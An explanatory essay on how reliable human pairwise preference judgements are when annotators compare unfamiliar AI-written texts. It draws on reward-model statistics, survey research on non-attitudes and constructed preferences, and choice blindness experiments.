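# How reliable are human preference judgements on unfamiliar text?

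## What is an annotator asked to do when comparing two unfamiliar texts?

Much of the evidence about how well language models write comes from annotators, who read two passages and say which is better. This judgement is usually called a pairwise comparison. Some annotators are crowd workers on online platforms; others are specialists or volunteers. AI developers use their choices to train and rank systems, and some examiners grade essays by a similar procedure. The annotator typically has never seen either passage before, may know little about the subject, and has no personal use for the answer. How reliable the choice is under those conditions depends partly on what the annotator does in the minute or so before making it.

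Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what they can do about a landlord who is keeping a third of their deposit to repaint the flat. The tenant says they lived there for four years, left only ordinary scuffs on the walls, and moved out three weeks ago. An annotator who doesn't know the tenant sees this question above two answers, side by side, and is asked to choose the better one. Answer A, four sentences long, explains that landlords generally cannot charge for ordinary wear, and suggests asking for an itemised list of costs and then trying a deposit dispute service. Answer B fills the screen. It opens with sympathy, uses headings, and states that the landlord had fourteen days to return the money and has now lost the right to keep any of it. The annotator reads or skims both, clicks B, and moves on to the next pair.

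The dataset records the question, the winning answer and the losing answer. It may not record how clearly B won, and it doesn't show whether the annotator wondered about the fourteen-day deadline. Such deadlines exist only in some places, and the tenant never mentioned a country. B is much more useful to the tenant than A if it is right, but if it is wrong, the tenant is about to send a confident and mistaken letter.

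Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed annotators a context and two AI responses and asked them to pick the better one. Other researchers use a much more detailed procedure. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports by AI systems. Their software shuffled the two reports and hid which system had produced each. Annotators had to write down what the query called for, read both reports in full without comparing them, and then review the pair for alignment with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence. If these criteria conflicted, alignment took priority. Annotators then chose a report and gave their main reason in a sentence or so. They could also rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers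 encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and flagged any comparison that took under three.

Lv and colleagues also banned ties. In pilot studies, annotators had used the tie option for borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. The researchers instead settled doubtful cases by a majority vote of at least three annotators. This is defensible, but it means that an annotator with no preference leaves the same label as one with a strong preference. The only difference would be an optional confidence mark, which the researchers used only to send weak pairs back for another look.

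The wording of the question also matters. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could answer "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge", and put correctness ahead of fluency and politeness. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tell annotators to judge content rather than presentation. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead picked the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from A much better to B much better. An honest person comparing the tenancy answers under these three sets of instructions might choose "cannot judge", A, and B slightly better, respectively, without changing their mind about either answer.

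### What "unfamiliar" covers

A passage can be unfamiliar because the annotator has not read it before, because the annotator does not know the subject, or because it answers somebody else's question. All three reasons apply to the paid stranger in the tenancy example, but they don't always occur together. A housing lawyer judging the same answers has not read them before and is not the tenant, but would immediately spot the missing country. The tenant may know no law, but knows where the flat is, how much the money matters and whether a fight with the landlord is worth having. If the original annotator sees the pair again next week, the text is no longer new, but the annotator still knows little about the law or the tenant.

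Reading for longer helps an annotator with a new text but does little to make up for not knowing, say, housing law. Lv and colleagues let annotators flag pairs outside their expertise and passed those pairs to someone else. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes another approach, in which annotators judging answers to search queries saw reference notes and an analysis of what the searcher wanted. The model being trained produced that analysis, so the annotators' understanding of the searcher's purpose came partly from the model.

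The gap between the annotator and the person asking is harder to close. A first-person judgement is made by the person who will receive the text, and a third-person judgement is made by anyone else. Lv and colleagues wanted a third-person judgement of how useful a report would be to a reader with the need expressed in the query. But software had generated their queries from a web of linked facts, and a language model had then rephrased them to resemble real users' questions, so there was no such reader to ask whether the annotators had chosen well. Synthetic queries are easy to produce and cover many subjects, and the annotators could still check whether a report answered the question as written.

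### Where the choices go

In 2026 these judgements still feed into the training of leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its systems. Developers commonly use human comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score texts as people would, and then adjust the main model towards higher scores. Each comparison can rest on only a few people's judgements. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains a reward model on judgements about handling private information, the median was two annotators per prompt. Some developers collect no new judgements. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its scores from an existing open reward model.

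People's preferences are also used to rank models. Arena, a public website, lets visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the official rankings, and the site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. Unlike a paid annotator, a visitor who asks about their own tenancy deposit is judging answers to their own question, but they may know just as little about tenancy law.

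Language models now do much of the comparing themselves, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes human preference as still an important reference for validating them. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in software engineering. Several people rate an item on a scale, researchers treat the median or mean as the truth, and the automated judge scores well if its rating is close to that value. He and colleagues object that several ratings of a contested item may be defensible, so the median is not necessarily more correct than the others. Their data are ratings rather than pairs, but the same objection could be made to a two-to-one vote between answers A and B.

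### The model behind the click

To turn clicks into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that an annotator picks A over B, sA and sB are the quality scores of the two texts, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88 and a gap of 3 about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 104 and 103. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value. The scores are for single answers in reward modelling and for whole models on Arena.

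Training uses the formula to infer scores from human choices. The reward model scores both answers, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the human chose. If it scored the chosen answer one point higher, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scored the chosen answer one point lower, the penalty is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the human's order. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the human choices.

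*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states the standard assumption that every answer has a human-preference reward that is "fixed but unknown". Under this assumption, an annotator's choice is a noisy measurement of a fixed difference in quality, and the smaller the difference, the more often the choice puts the two texts in the wrong order. Wu argues that in practice developers assume something stronger, that measurements from different people, wordings and settings are interchangeable, so one annotation per pair is enough. If, as many psychologists hold, people often form a preference while answering, there may be no fixed difference to measure.

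*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions and adds that real data often violate them. Preferences must be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A single number must capture everything that matters about a text, so B's warmth and A's caution must be weighed on one scale. The probability of preferring one text must depend only on the gap between the two scores, not on who is judging. The housing lawyer and the layperson must therefore have the same sA and sB, which seems a strong assumption in the tenancy case.

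The formula gives the same gap whether annotators waver or are firmly divided. If 70 percent of annotators, each asked once, pick A, the gap is about 0.85. They might all be waverers, each with a 0.7 probability of picking A on any given day. Or they might all have firm views, with 70 percent preferring A and 30 percent preferring B. In both cases, two annotators chosen at random agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If everyone is shown the pair again, those with firm views all repeat their choice, while the waverers do so only 58 percent of the time.

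Test-retest agreement is how often a person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again, while inter-annotator agreement is how often different people make the same choice on the same pair. A dataset with only one judgement per person on each pair contains no direct information about test-retest agreement. Even a retest is an imperfect measure, since someone who remembers their first choice may repeat it out of habit.

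### Reliability, validity and chance

Both kinds of agreement concern reliability, the degree to which repeated or parallel judgements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer would always agree with each other and with themselves, but they would send the tenant answer B whether or not the fourteen-day rule exists. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, makes the general point that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which is a likely problem in the tenancy case.

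More votes make a model's score more precise, but they don't show what voters are rewarding. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that Arena released under its earlier name, includes an example in which the top model scores 1124, with a 95 percent interval from about 1118 to 1131. That interval would narrow as votes accumulate even if voters were rewarding length. Arena also fits an extended version of the ranking model to adjust for style, but this can correct only for features that someone has thought to include.

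Validity also needs a target. The click on B might be meant to measure legal accuracy, or what the tenant would like to read, or what would get the money back, and a judgement can be good evidence for one of these and poor evidence for another. Reliability is easier to calculate, though raw agreement flatters it, because two people clicking at random between two answers will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

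kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

If two annotators each pick A half the time, they would both pick A on a quarter of the pairs by chance and both pick B on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. If they actually agree on 70 of 100 pairs, kappa is (0.70 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could get this score if they both saw the same right answer on 40 pairs and guessed at random on the other 60, or if they both leaned mildly towards the same text in every pair. Lv and colleagues reviewed any batch in which a version of kappa for several annotators fell below 0.4, which is equivalent to 70 percent agreement when choices are evenly split.

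The correction for chance agreement depends on how evenly the annotators' choices are split between A and B. If both annotators picked A on 80 of the 100 pairs and still agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa only about 0.06. Shuffling the answers between left and right usually prevents such an uneven split.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the evenly split example, it is also about 0.40. It works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. It can also weight a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, which makes it suitable for the graded ratings that He and colleagues analyse.

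## Does an annotator hold a preference before the question is put?

The formula that turns clicks into scores treats an annotator's choice as a measurement of a preference they already held. In the tenancy example, the annotator had never seen answer B, so they couldn't already have preferred it. They may have had a general taste, say for warm and thorough replies, that B satisfied, or they may have had no relevant taste and formed a judgement on the spot. Political scientists and psychologists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly using opinion polls and gambles, and their evidence suggests that many responses don't reflect anything the person held beforehand.

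### Opinions that appear when someone asks

Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Party loyalty was far more stable. Answers were least stable on the roles of government and private business in areas like housing, which Converse thought most people had probably never considered before the interview.

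Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report. An answer given without an opinion is now called a non-attitude. Converse's "black-and-white" model assumes that people either hold a firm view or guess. Under this model, if 65 percent of people give the same answer in two interviews, 30 percent have firm views and 70 percent are guessing, since everyone in the first group repeats their answer and half of the second group does so by chance. But about 65 percent would also match if nobody guessed and every respondent had a usual answer that they gave 77 percent of the time.

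People will also give opinions on things that don't exist. George Bishop and colleagues asked about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which Congress had never passed. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, about a third of respondents took a side, but no more than 10 percent did so when they could answer "no opinion". HuffPost reports that in one of these experiments, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion from 24 to 4 percent. Bishop and colleagues suspected that some people were unwilling to admit ignorance. Such people may form an opinion when asked, based on cues in the question's wording.

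An annotator can read both answers, so they are better placed to form a preference than someone asked about an imaginary law. Still, Bishop's results suggest that when researchers ban ties, as Lv and colleagues did, some people who would have chosen a tie will pick an answer without having formed a preference.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also have many views about a question without having a fixed answer to it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets with roughly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students picked the bet they would rather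 play in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

If both answers reflected the same underlying value, students should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73 percent) later put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Reversals in the other direction were rare, and 83 percent of students never made one. Indifference doesn't seem to explain the result, because students stated equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

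Real money reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made each decision three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still priced the riskier bet higher in about 56 percent of the cases where they had chosen the safer one.

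Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people asked to price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the prize has the most influence on the price. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so other features count for more. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets gave this some support. The amounts students could lose predicted their choices but not their prices, while the relative size of the prizes predicted their prices but not their choices.

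Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a student who chose the safer of two bets on all three occasions. He priced that bet at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. Asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah". His choices and his prices each ranked the bets the same way every time, but the two rankings contradicted each other. An annotator could likewise pick answer A over answer B every week, yet give B the higher rating every week. A researcher who repeated only the comparison would find a stable preference for A.

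Slovic drew a general conclusion from results of this kind in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). As *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, people form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. The result is called a constructed preference.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) assumes that most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which it calls considerations. It proposes that a poll question brings some of these to mind, especially any that earlier questions have just raised, and that people answer on that basis. In one Cold War experiment the paper discusses, 37 percent of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73 percent among people who were first asked whether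 American reporters should be allowed into Russia, presumably because that question made them think about fairness.

Zaller and Feldman also looked at interviews with the same people in January and June 1980. Only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. Converse would attribute many of the changed answers to people having no opinion, while Zaller and Feldman attribute them to people having several opinions on the same question.

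Suppose eight considerations could occur to the annotator in the tenancy example, five favouring B and three favouring A. If the annotator goes with the first one that comes to mind, they will pick B 62.5 percent of the time and reach the same verdict in two sittings only 53 percent of the time. If three considerations come to mind and the majority wins, the figures rise to 71 and 59 percent. Each consideration might be sensible, but the annotator has no single preference for the click to record. A checklist like the one Lv and colleagues used might help by bringing more of the considerations to mind at every sitting.

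### The case for preferences that were there all along

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to vague questions rather than to the respondents. A voter with firm views on housing may not know whether a question about the government's role refers to building homes or regulating rents, and may read it differently on different days. Achen estimated how vague the questions and answer categories were, applied the estimates to the main earlier study, and found that this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

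It is hard to tell from the data whether a question is vague or respondents are guessing. If people's opinions were gradually changing, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart. In Converse's data, they typically agreed about as well. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 over both intervals. An analyst who assumes that everyone has a true opinion will conclude that opinions did not change and that the question measured them badly. But an analyst who assumes that some people hold firm opinions and the rest guess would expect the same pattern, because guesses agree no less over four years than over two. Zaller and Feldman complain that "measurement error", as used in this debate, is little more than another name for unexplained variation.

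Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested these explanations directly, using 59 surveys. In most of the questions, people chose between two options described by lists of attributes, such as two candidates for office. This is fairly close to comparing two unfamiliar texts, since the respondents were seeing these particular options for the first time. They then answered the identical question again after a few similar ones. Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23 percent gave a different answer the second time, usually only moments later, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

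If Achen is right, clearer questions should produce steadier answers. Jenke and King corrected known faults in four questions from a national election survey, but instability rose slightly for two and fell slightly for two, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. If Zaller and Feldman are right, answers should be steadier when the same priming question comes before both versions, because the same considerations are then fresh each time. This made almost no difference either, although one shared priming question may have little effect on which of many considerations come to mind.

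Jenke and King think a large part of the instability is randomness in how people make decisions, even when they know what they want. In one of eight experiments on this, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate, and asked them to vote for four separate offices. Voting for A every time would give the best chance of being right, but 45 percent split their votes. The average across the eight experiments was 50.5 percent. Some respondents may have been hedging deliberately, which isn't the same as wavering over one question. Still, the results make it hard to treat a single change of answer as proof that someone had no preference.

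Jenke and King also reject Converse's explanation, arguing that people's views on major political issues are real and resist persuasion. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance about annotators, few of whom have a long-standing view on how to word advice about a stranger's deposit.

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them. He treated the anomalies that psychologists find as errors that people correct through practice and reflection, so preference reversals would be mistakes made through inexperience. Several experiments have found that anomalies fade as people gain experience of a market, but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman rejected Plott's argument, according to *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024).

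Practice also seems to help only when it comes with feedback. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) found that repeated trials reduced a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles only when participants received feedback. Annotators rarely get any. The person who clicked B will never hear whether the landlord paid, so experience may not give annotators stable preferences even if it can do so elsewhere.

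Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), accepts that context influences preferences but argues that the evidence that people construct them when asked is overstated. People find it hard to judge one attribute in isolation or to trade it off against another, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Experiments that exploit this difficulty make preferences look more malleable than they are in ordinary life. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson, lists two further claims, that inherent preferences are common and important and that some are dormant.

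Probably the best argument that annotators have prior preferences is that some of their dislikes predate the text. Someone who has always been irritated by padded letters may dislike a new one at first sight. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, objects that the idea of an "inherent" preference is unclear and that constructed preferences can also be stable. An annotator who thinks of the same considerations on every reading will keep constructing the same verdict, so stability alone doesn't settle whether Simonson is right about inherent preferences.

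### Ghafouri and colleagues' four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this debate to the data that developers use to train AI systems. They argue that researchers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four types, listed here with their examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies.

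| Type | What it is | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | The reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view from whichever features stand out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
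| Measurement artefact | The annotator is confused or careless, or the task is faulty | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Annotators can each answer consistently and still interpret the question differently. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question won't reveal this difference, and suggest interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

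To find inconsistencies, the researchers looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated. Software converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more on a scale of about 100. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

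They then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. They classified 25 of these (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

### How far the figures go

The 57 percent is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so it doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among all annotations, or even among repeated ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses. One person's behaviour may also account for three of the 44 cases, because the "Hello" exchange has three scores, which make three inconsistent pairs.

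The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They counted an inconsistency as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a preference that someone might have about the content. They then found that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, and took this link between content and classification as support for their scheme. This is partly circular, because they had used the content to help classify the cases.

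PRISM participants rated replies in their own conversations, which gives them an advantage over the annotator in the tenancy example, who has to guess what the tenant wants. It also offers another explanation for some of the changes in their scores. A cheerful greeting may be welcome at the start of a conversation and annoying after the chatbot has failed to answer a question. A person who scores it 100 and then 10 could be reacting to a real difference in how useful it was, although the middle score of 50 makes this explanation harder to check.

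The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their pairs, but the rate for all 683 pairs together was 19.9 percent. The median appears to come from a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, which the appendix reports at the same similarity threshold of 0.90. In that pool, 54.9 percent of pairs were inconsistent. Annotators with many pairs could also cause the gap by being unusually consistent, but the difference in pools is a simpler explanation. In PluriHarms, where both figures seem to use the same pairs, the median and overall rates are almost equal, at 36.7 and 35.7 percent.

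The larger pool probably includes many pairs that shared a prompt but not a reply. PRISM participants scored several models' replies to the same opening message, and it is reasonable to give a good reply 80 and a bad one 40. Even in the smaller set of 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. The 56.4 percent therefore doesn't show how often a typical person contradicts themselves.

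A similar problem affects the 240 inconsistent pairs in PluriHarms. They come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven equivalent in meaning. In the other four, the researchers expected raters to find one prompt more harmful. According to the appendix, about 106 of the 240 are cases in which raters did so, scoring that prompt more than 15 points higher.

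The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of those cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. This person seems to have formed a judgement from the wording. But raters scored the first request 15 points higher on average, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

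All of these figures concern ratings, which don't translate directly into pairwise comparisons. An annotator who scores A and B at 80 and 60 one week and at 60 and 40 the next has lowered both scores by 20 points but would choose A both times. If the scores were 62 and 60, a shift of three points on one text could reverse the choice. The study shows that people use a rating scale inconsistently, but it doesn't show how often they would change their minds about which text is better.

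### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential finding is that inconsistency was associated with lower harm scores. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was -0.65. If inconsistent raters are also more lenient, adding more of them won't cancel the error.

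The end of the scale might produce part of this link. Someone whose scores are all between 90 and 100 can't have a 15-point gap, however carelessly they rate. But Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure here. They sorted prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in random sets of the same person's ratings:

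inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings

This corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scale's upper limit can compress a person's scores in a harmful theme without compressing their scores for harmless prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are harmless and two raters give each of them 5. On five prompts in a harmful theme, the lenient rater gives 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The strict rater would score each 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so they give 70, 80, 90, 100 and 100. The variance within the theme is 200 for the lenient rater and 136 for the strict one. The strict rater's harmful and harmless scores are also further apart, which increases the expected variance in random sets. If the rest of each person's scores follow the same pattern, the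 ratio is about 0.3 for the lenient rater and about 0.1 for the strict one, even though both see the same differences between the prompts.

The ratio has a more basic flaw as a measure of consistency. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who notices the differences will have a higher ratio than one who gives everything 100. The apparent link between consistency and strictness may partly reflect strict raters making fewer distinctions. Still, most people's ratios were below 1, meaning that raters generally treated prompts on the same theme more alike than random ones, which is some evidence of stable views.

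The claim that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6 percent of harm verdicts depends on the same ratio. The simulation behind it repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's score was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11 percent. The reported 18.6 percent is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150.

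Some verdicts clearly depend on who is voting. But removing the less consistent half also removes many of the more lenient raters, which would move borderline prompts towards "harmful" even if consistency had no effect on verdicts. A fairer test would compare groups with the same average severity but different consistency. It would also need an independent measure of harm, since a stricter verdict isn't necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

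### What would count as a prior preference?

Nobody can show that an annotator preferred answer B before reading it, but a researcher could test whether an existing taste decided the choice. They might ask annotators what they value in practical advice some weeks before the comparison, so that the question is unlikely to prompt the later choice. If an existing taste did decide it, annotators who said they would rather have cautious advice than complete advice should tend to pick A. They should also favour the cautious answer in pairs on other subjects, and keep doing so when the researcher swaps left and right, rewords both answers or asks for ratings instead of a choice.

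Ghafouri and colleagues look for similar signs of a genuine preference, including stability over time and across wordings, and add that the preference should predict behaviour. In the tenancy case, the researcher could ask which answer the annotator would forward to a friend with the same problem. Choice blindness experiments test how firmly people hold a choice after making it. In these experiments, people fail to notice that the option handed back to them is the one they rejected.

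Repeating the same comparison is a much weaker test. Lichtenstein and Slovic's student made the same choice three times and still priced the other bet higher. Jenke and King point out that lasting dispositions and judgements formed when needed can produce identical survey data. A single reversal is also weak evidence, because almost a quarter of their respondents reversed within one survey. A researcher would need enough pairs to see whether the choices follow the stated taste more often than such wavering would allow.

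For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether an annotator held the preference before the question was put. The housing lawyer has no opinion about A or B before reading them, but forms one within a minute, after noticing that B states a deadline even though the tenant's country is unknown. This constructed judgement is much better evidence about which answer would help the tenant than a layperson's long-standing preference for headings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that even a variable preference can be worth training on, for example if someone picks A in 75 percent of contexts because they weigh legitimate considerations differently from one context to another.

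A judgement formed while reading can be good if it rests on things that matter for the purpose and that another careful reading would bring to mind again. The lawyer would very likely notice the missing country again next month, even after forgetting the pair. The annotator who clicked B might like the sympathetic opening one week and wonder about the fourteen days the next.

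## Do people notice when their choice between two texts is swapped?

In choice blindness experiments, the researcher hands people the option they rejected as if they had picked it, and asks for their reasons. Many people don't object, and some explain in detail why they prefer the option they turned down.

Wu swapped people's choices between AI answers, and they did not object to 91 percent of the swaps. Wu takes this as evidence against the assumption that annotators report stable preferences. I think this conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows, because people can have a preference when they choose and later miss a swap or keep quiet about it.

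### The reasons people give for their choices

The method grew out of a dispute about introspection. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, which Wu summarises, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

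A forum post, *The limits of introspection*, describes another of their experiments, in which word lists influenced which detergent people named. People who named Tide gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide", and only a third accepted that the words might have affected them. Taken together, these explanations left out the lists' influence, but any one person's could be right, because some people would have named Tide anyway.

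Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complain that researchers constantly cite Nisbett and Wilson but that no experimental programme has continued that work. Hall and colleagues tried to start one with choice blindness. If an experimenter secretly changes the outcome of a single choice, some of the reasons the person then gives cannot be why they chose.

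### Swapping a photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to swap participants' choices. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table for the participant to pick up and discuss. On some trials, the experimenter instead slid over a hidden card showing the rejected face, using a sleeve to cover the real choice. The participant saw no face for about two seconds during the switch.

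Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs, three of which involved a swap. The researchers dropped two people who saw through a badly performed swap, leaving 354 swaps. Participants caught 46 of these (13 percent) at the time, counting any sign of detection, including a vague remark that something had gone wrong.

The researchers then interviewed everyone, starting with what people thought of the experiment and ending with a full explanation of the trick. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed a swap could look through the photographs and pick out the false ones. Including these later detections, even from people who also wrongly picked genuine photographs, raised the total to at most 26 percent. If the researchers had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have added only one detection. When they described such a swap as a hypothetical, 84 percent of the people who had noticed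 nothing said they would spot it.

Some participants gave explanations that fitted only the face they were shown after the swap. A participant might choose a blonde woman, be shown a dark-haired woman instead, and praise her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile from someone holding a picture of a solemn face. The participants who gave these explanations hadn't objected to the swap, but they evidently remembered something about the face they chose.

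Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps immediately if told to look for them. Their experiment measures how closely people check an outcome when they have no reason to be suspicious. An annotator working through a batch of comparisons is in the same situation.

### Reversing moral and political answers

People may not care much which stranger's face they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some saw general principles, and others saw current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. The participants then read three of their answers aloud and explained them.

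A slip of paper on the first page carried the original statements. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed a new set underneath, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", for example. This reversed two of the three statements. The participant's rating beside each reversed statement was unchanged, so it now expressed the opposite view.

Participants caught 41 percent of these reversals at once and about 47 percent in total. The researchers left out neutral ratings, whose meaning a reversal doesn't change. 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and independent raters judged that 53 percent had argued unequivocally against their original position at least once. People were more likely to catch a reversal if they had given a more extreme rating, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals at the ends of the scale.

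During the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered participants' answers about taxes, nuclear power and other issues that divided the two main coalitions. The experimenter watched each participant fill in the form, secretly completed another that favoured the other side, and stuck it over the original. The 113 people whose answers were altered corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47 percent of these people corrected none. Those who made corrections said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the experimenter.

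The researchers then added up the answers, and 92 percent of participants accepted a total that contradicted their stated voting intention or, if they were undecided, their original answers. Their voting intentions moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the false total, compared with about 2 points towards the true total among people whose answers the researchers had not changed. The paper's headline figure of 48 percent willing to consider changing sides includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after. Only 10 percent switched from one coalition to the other.

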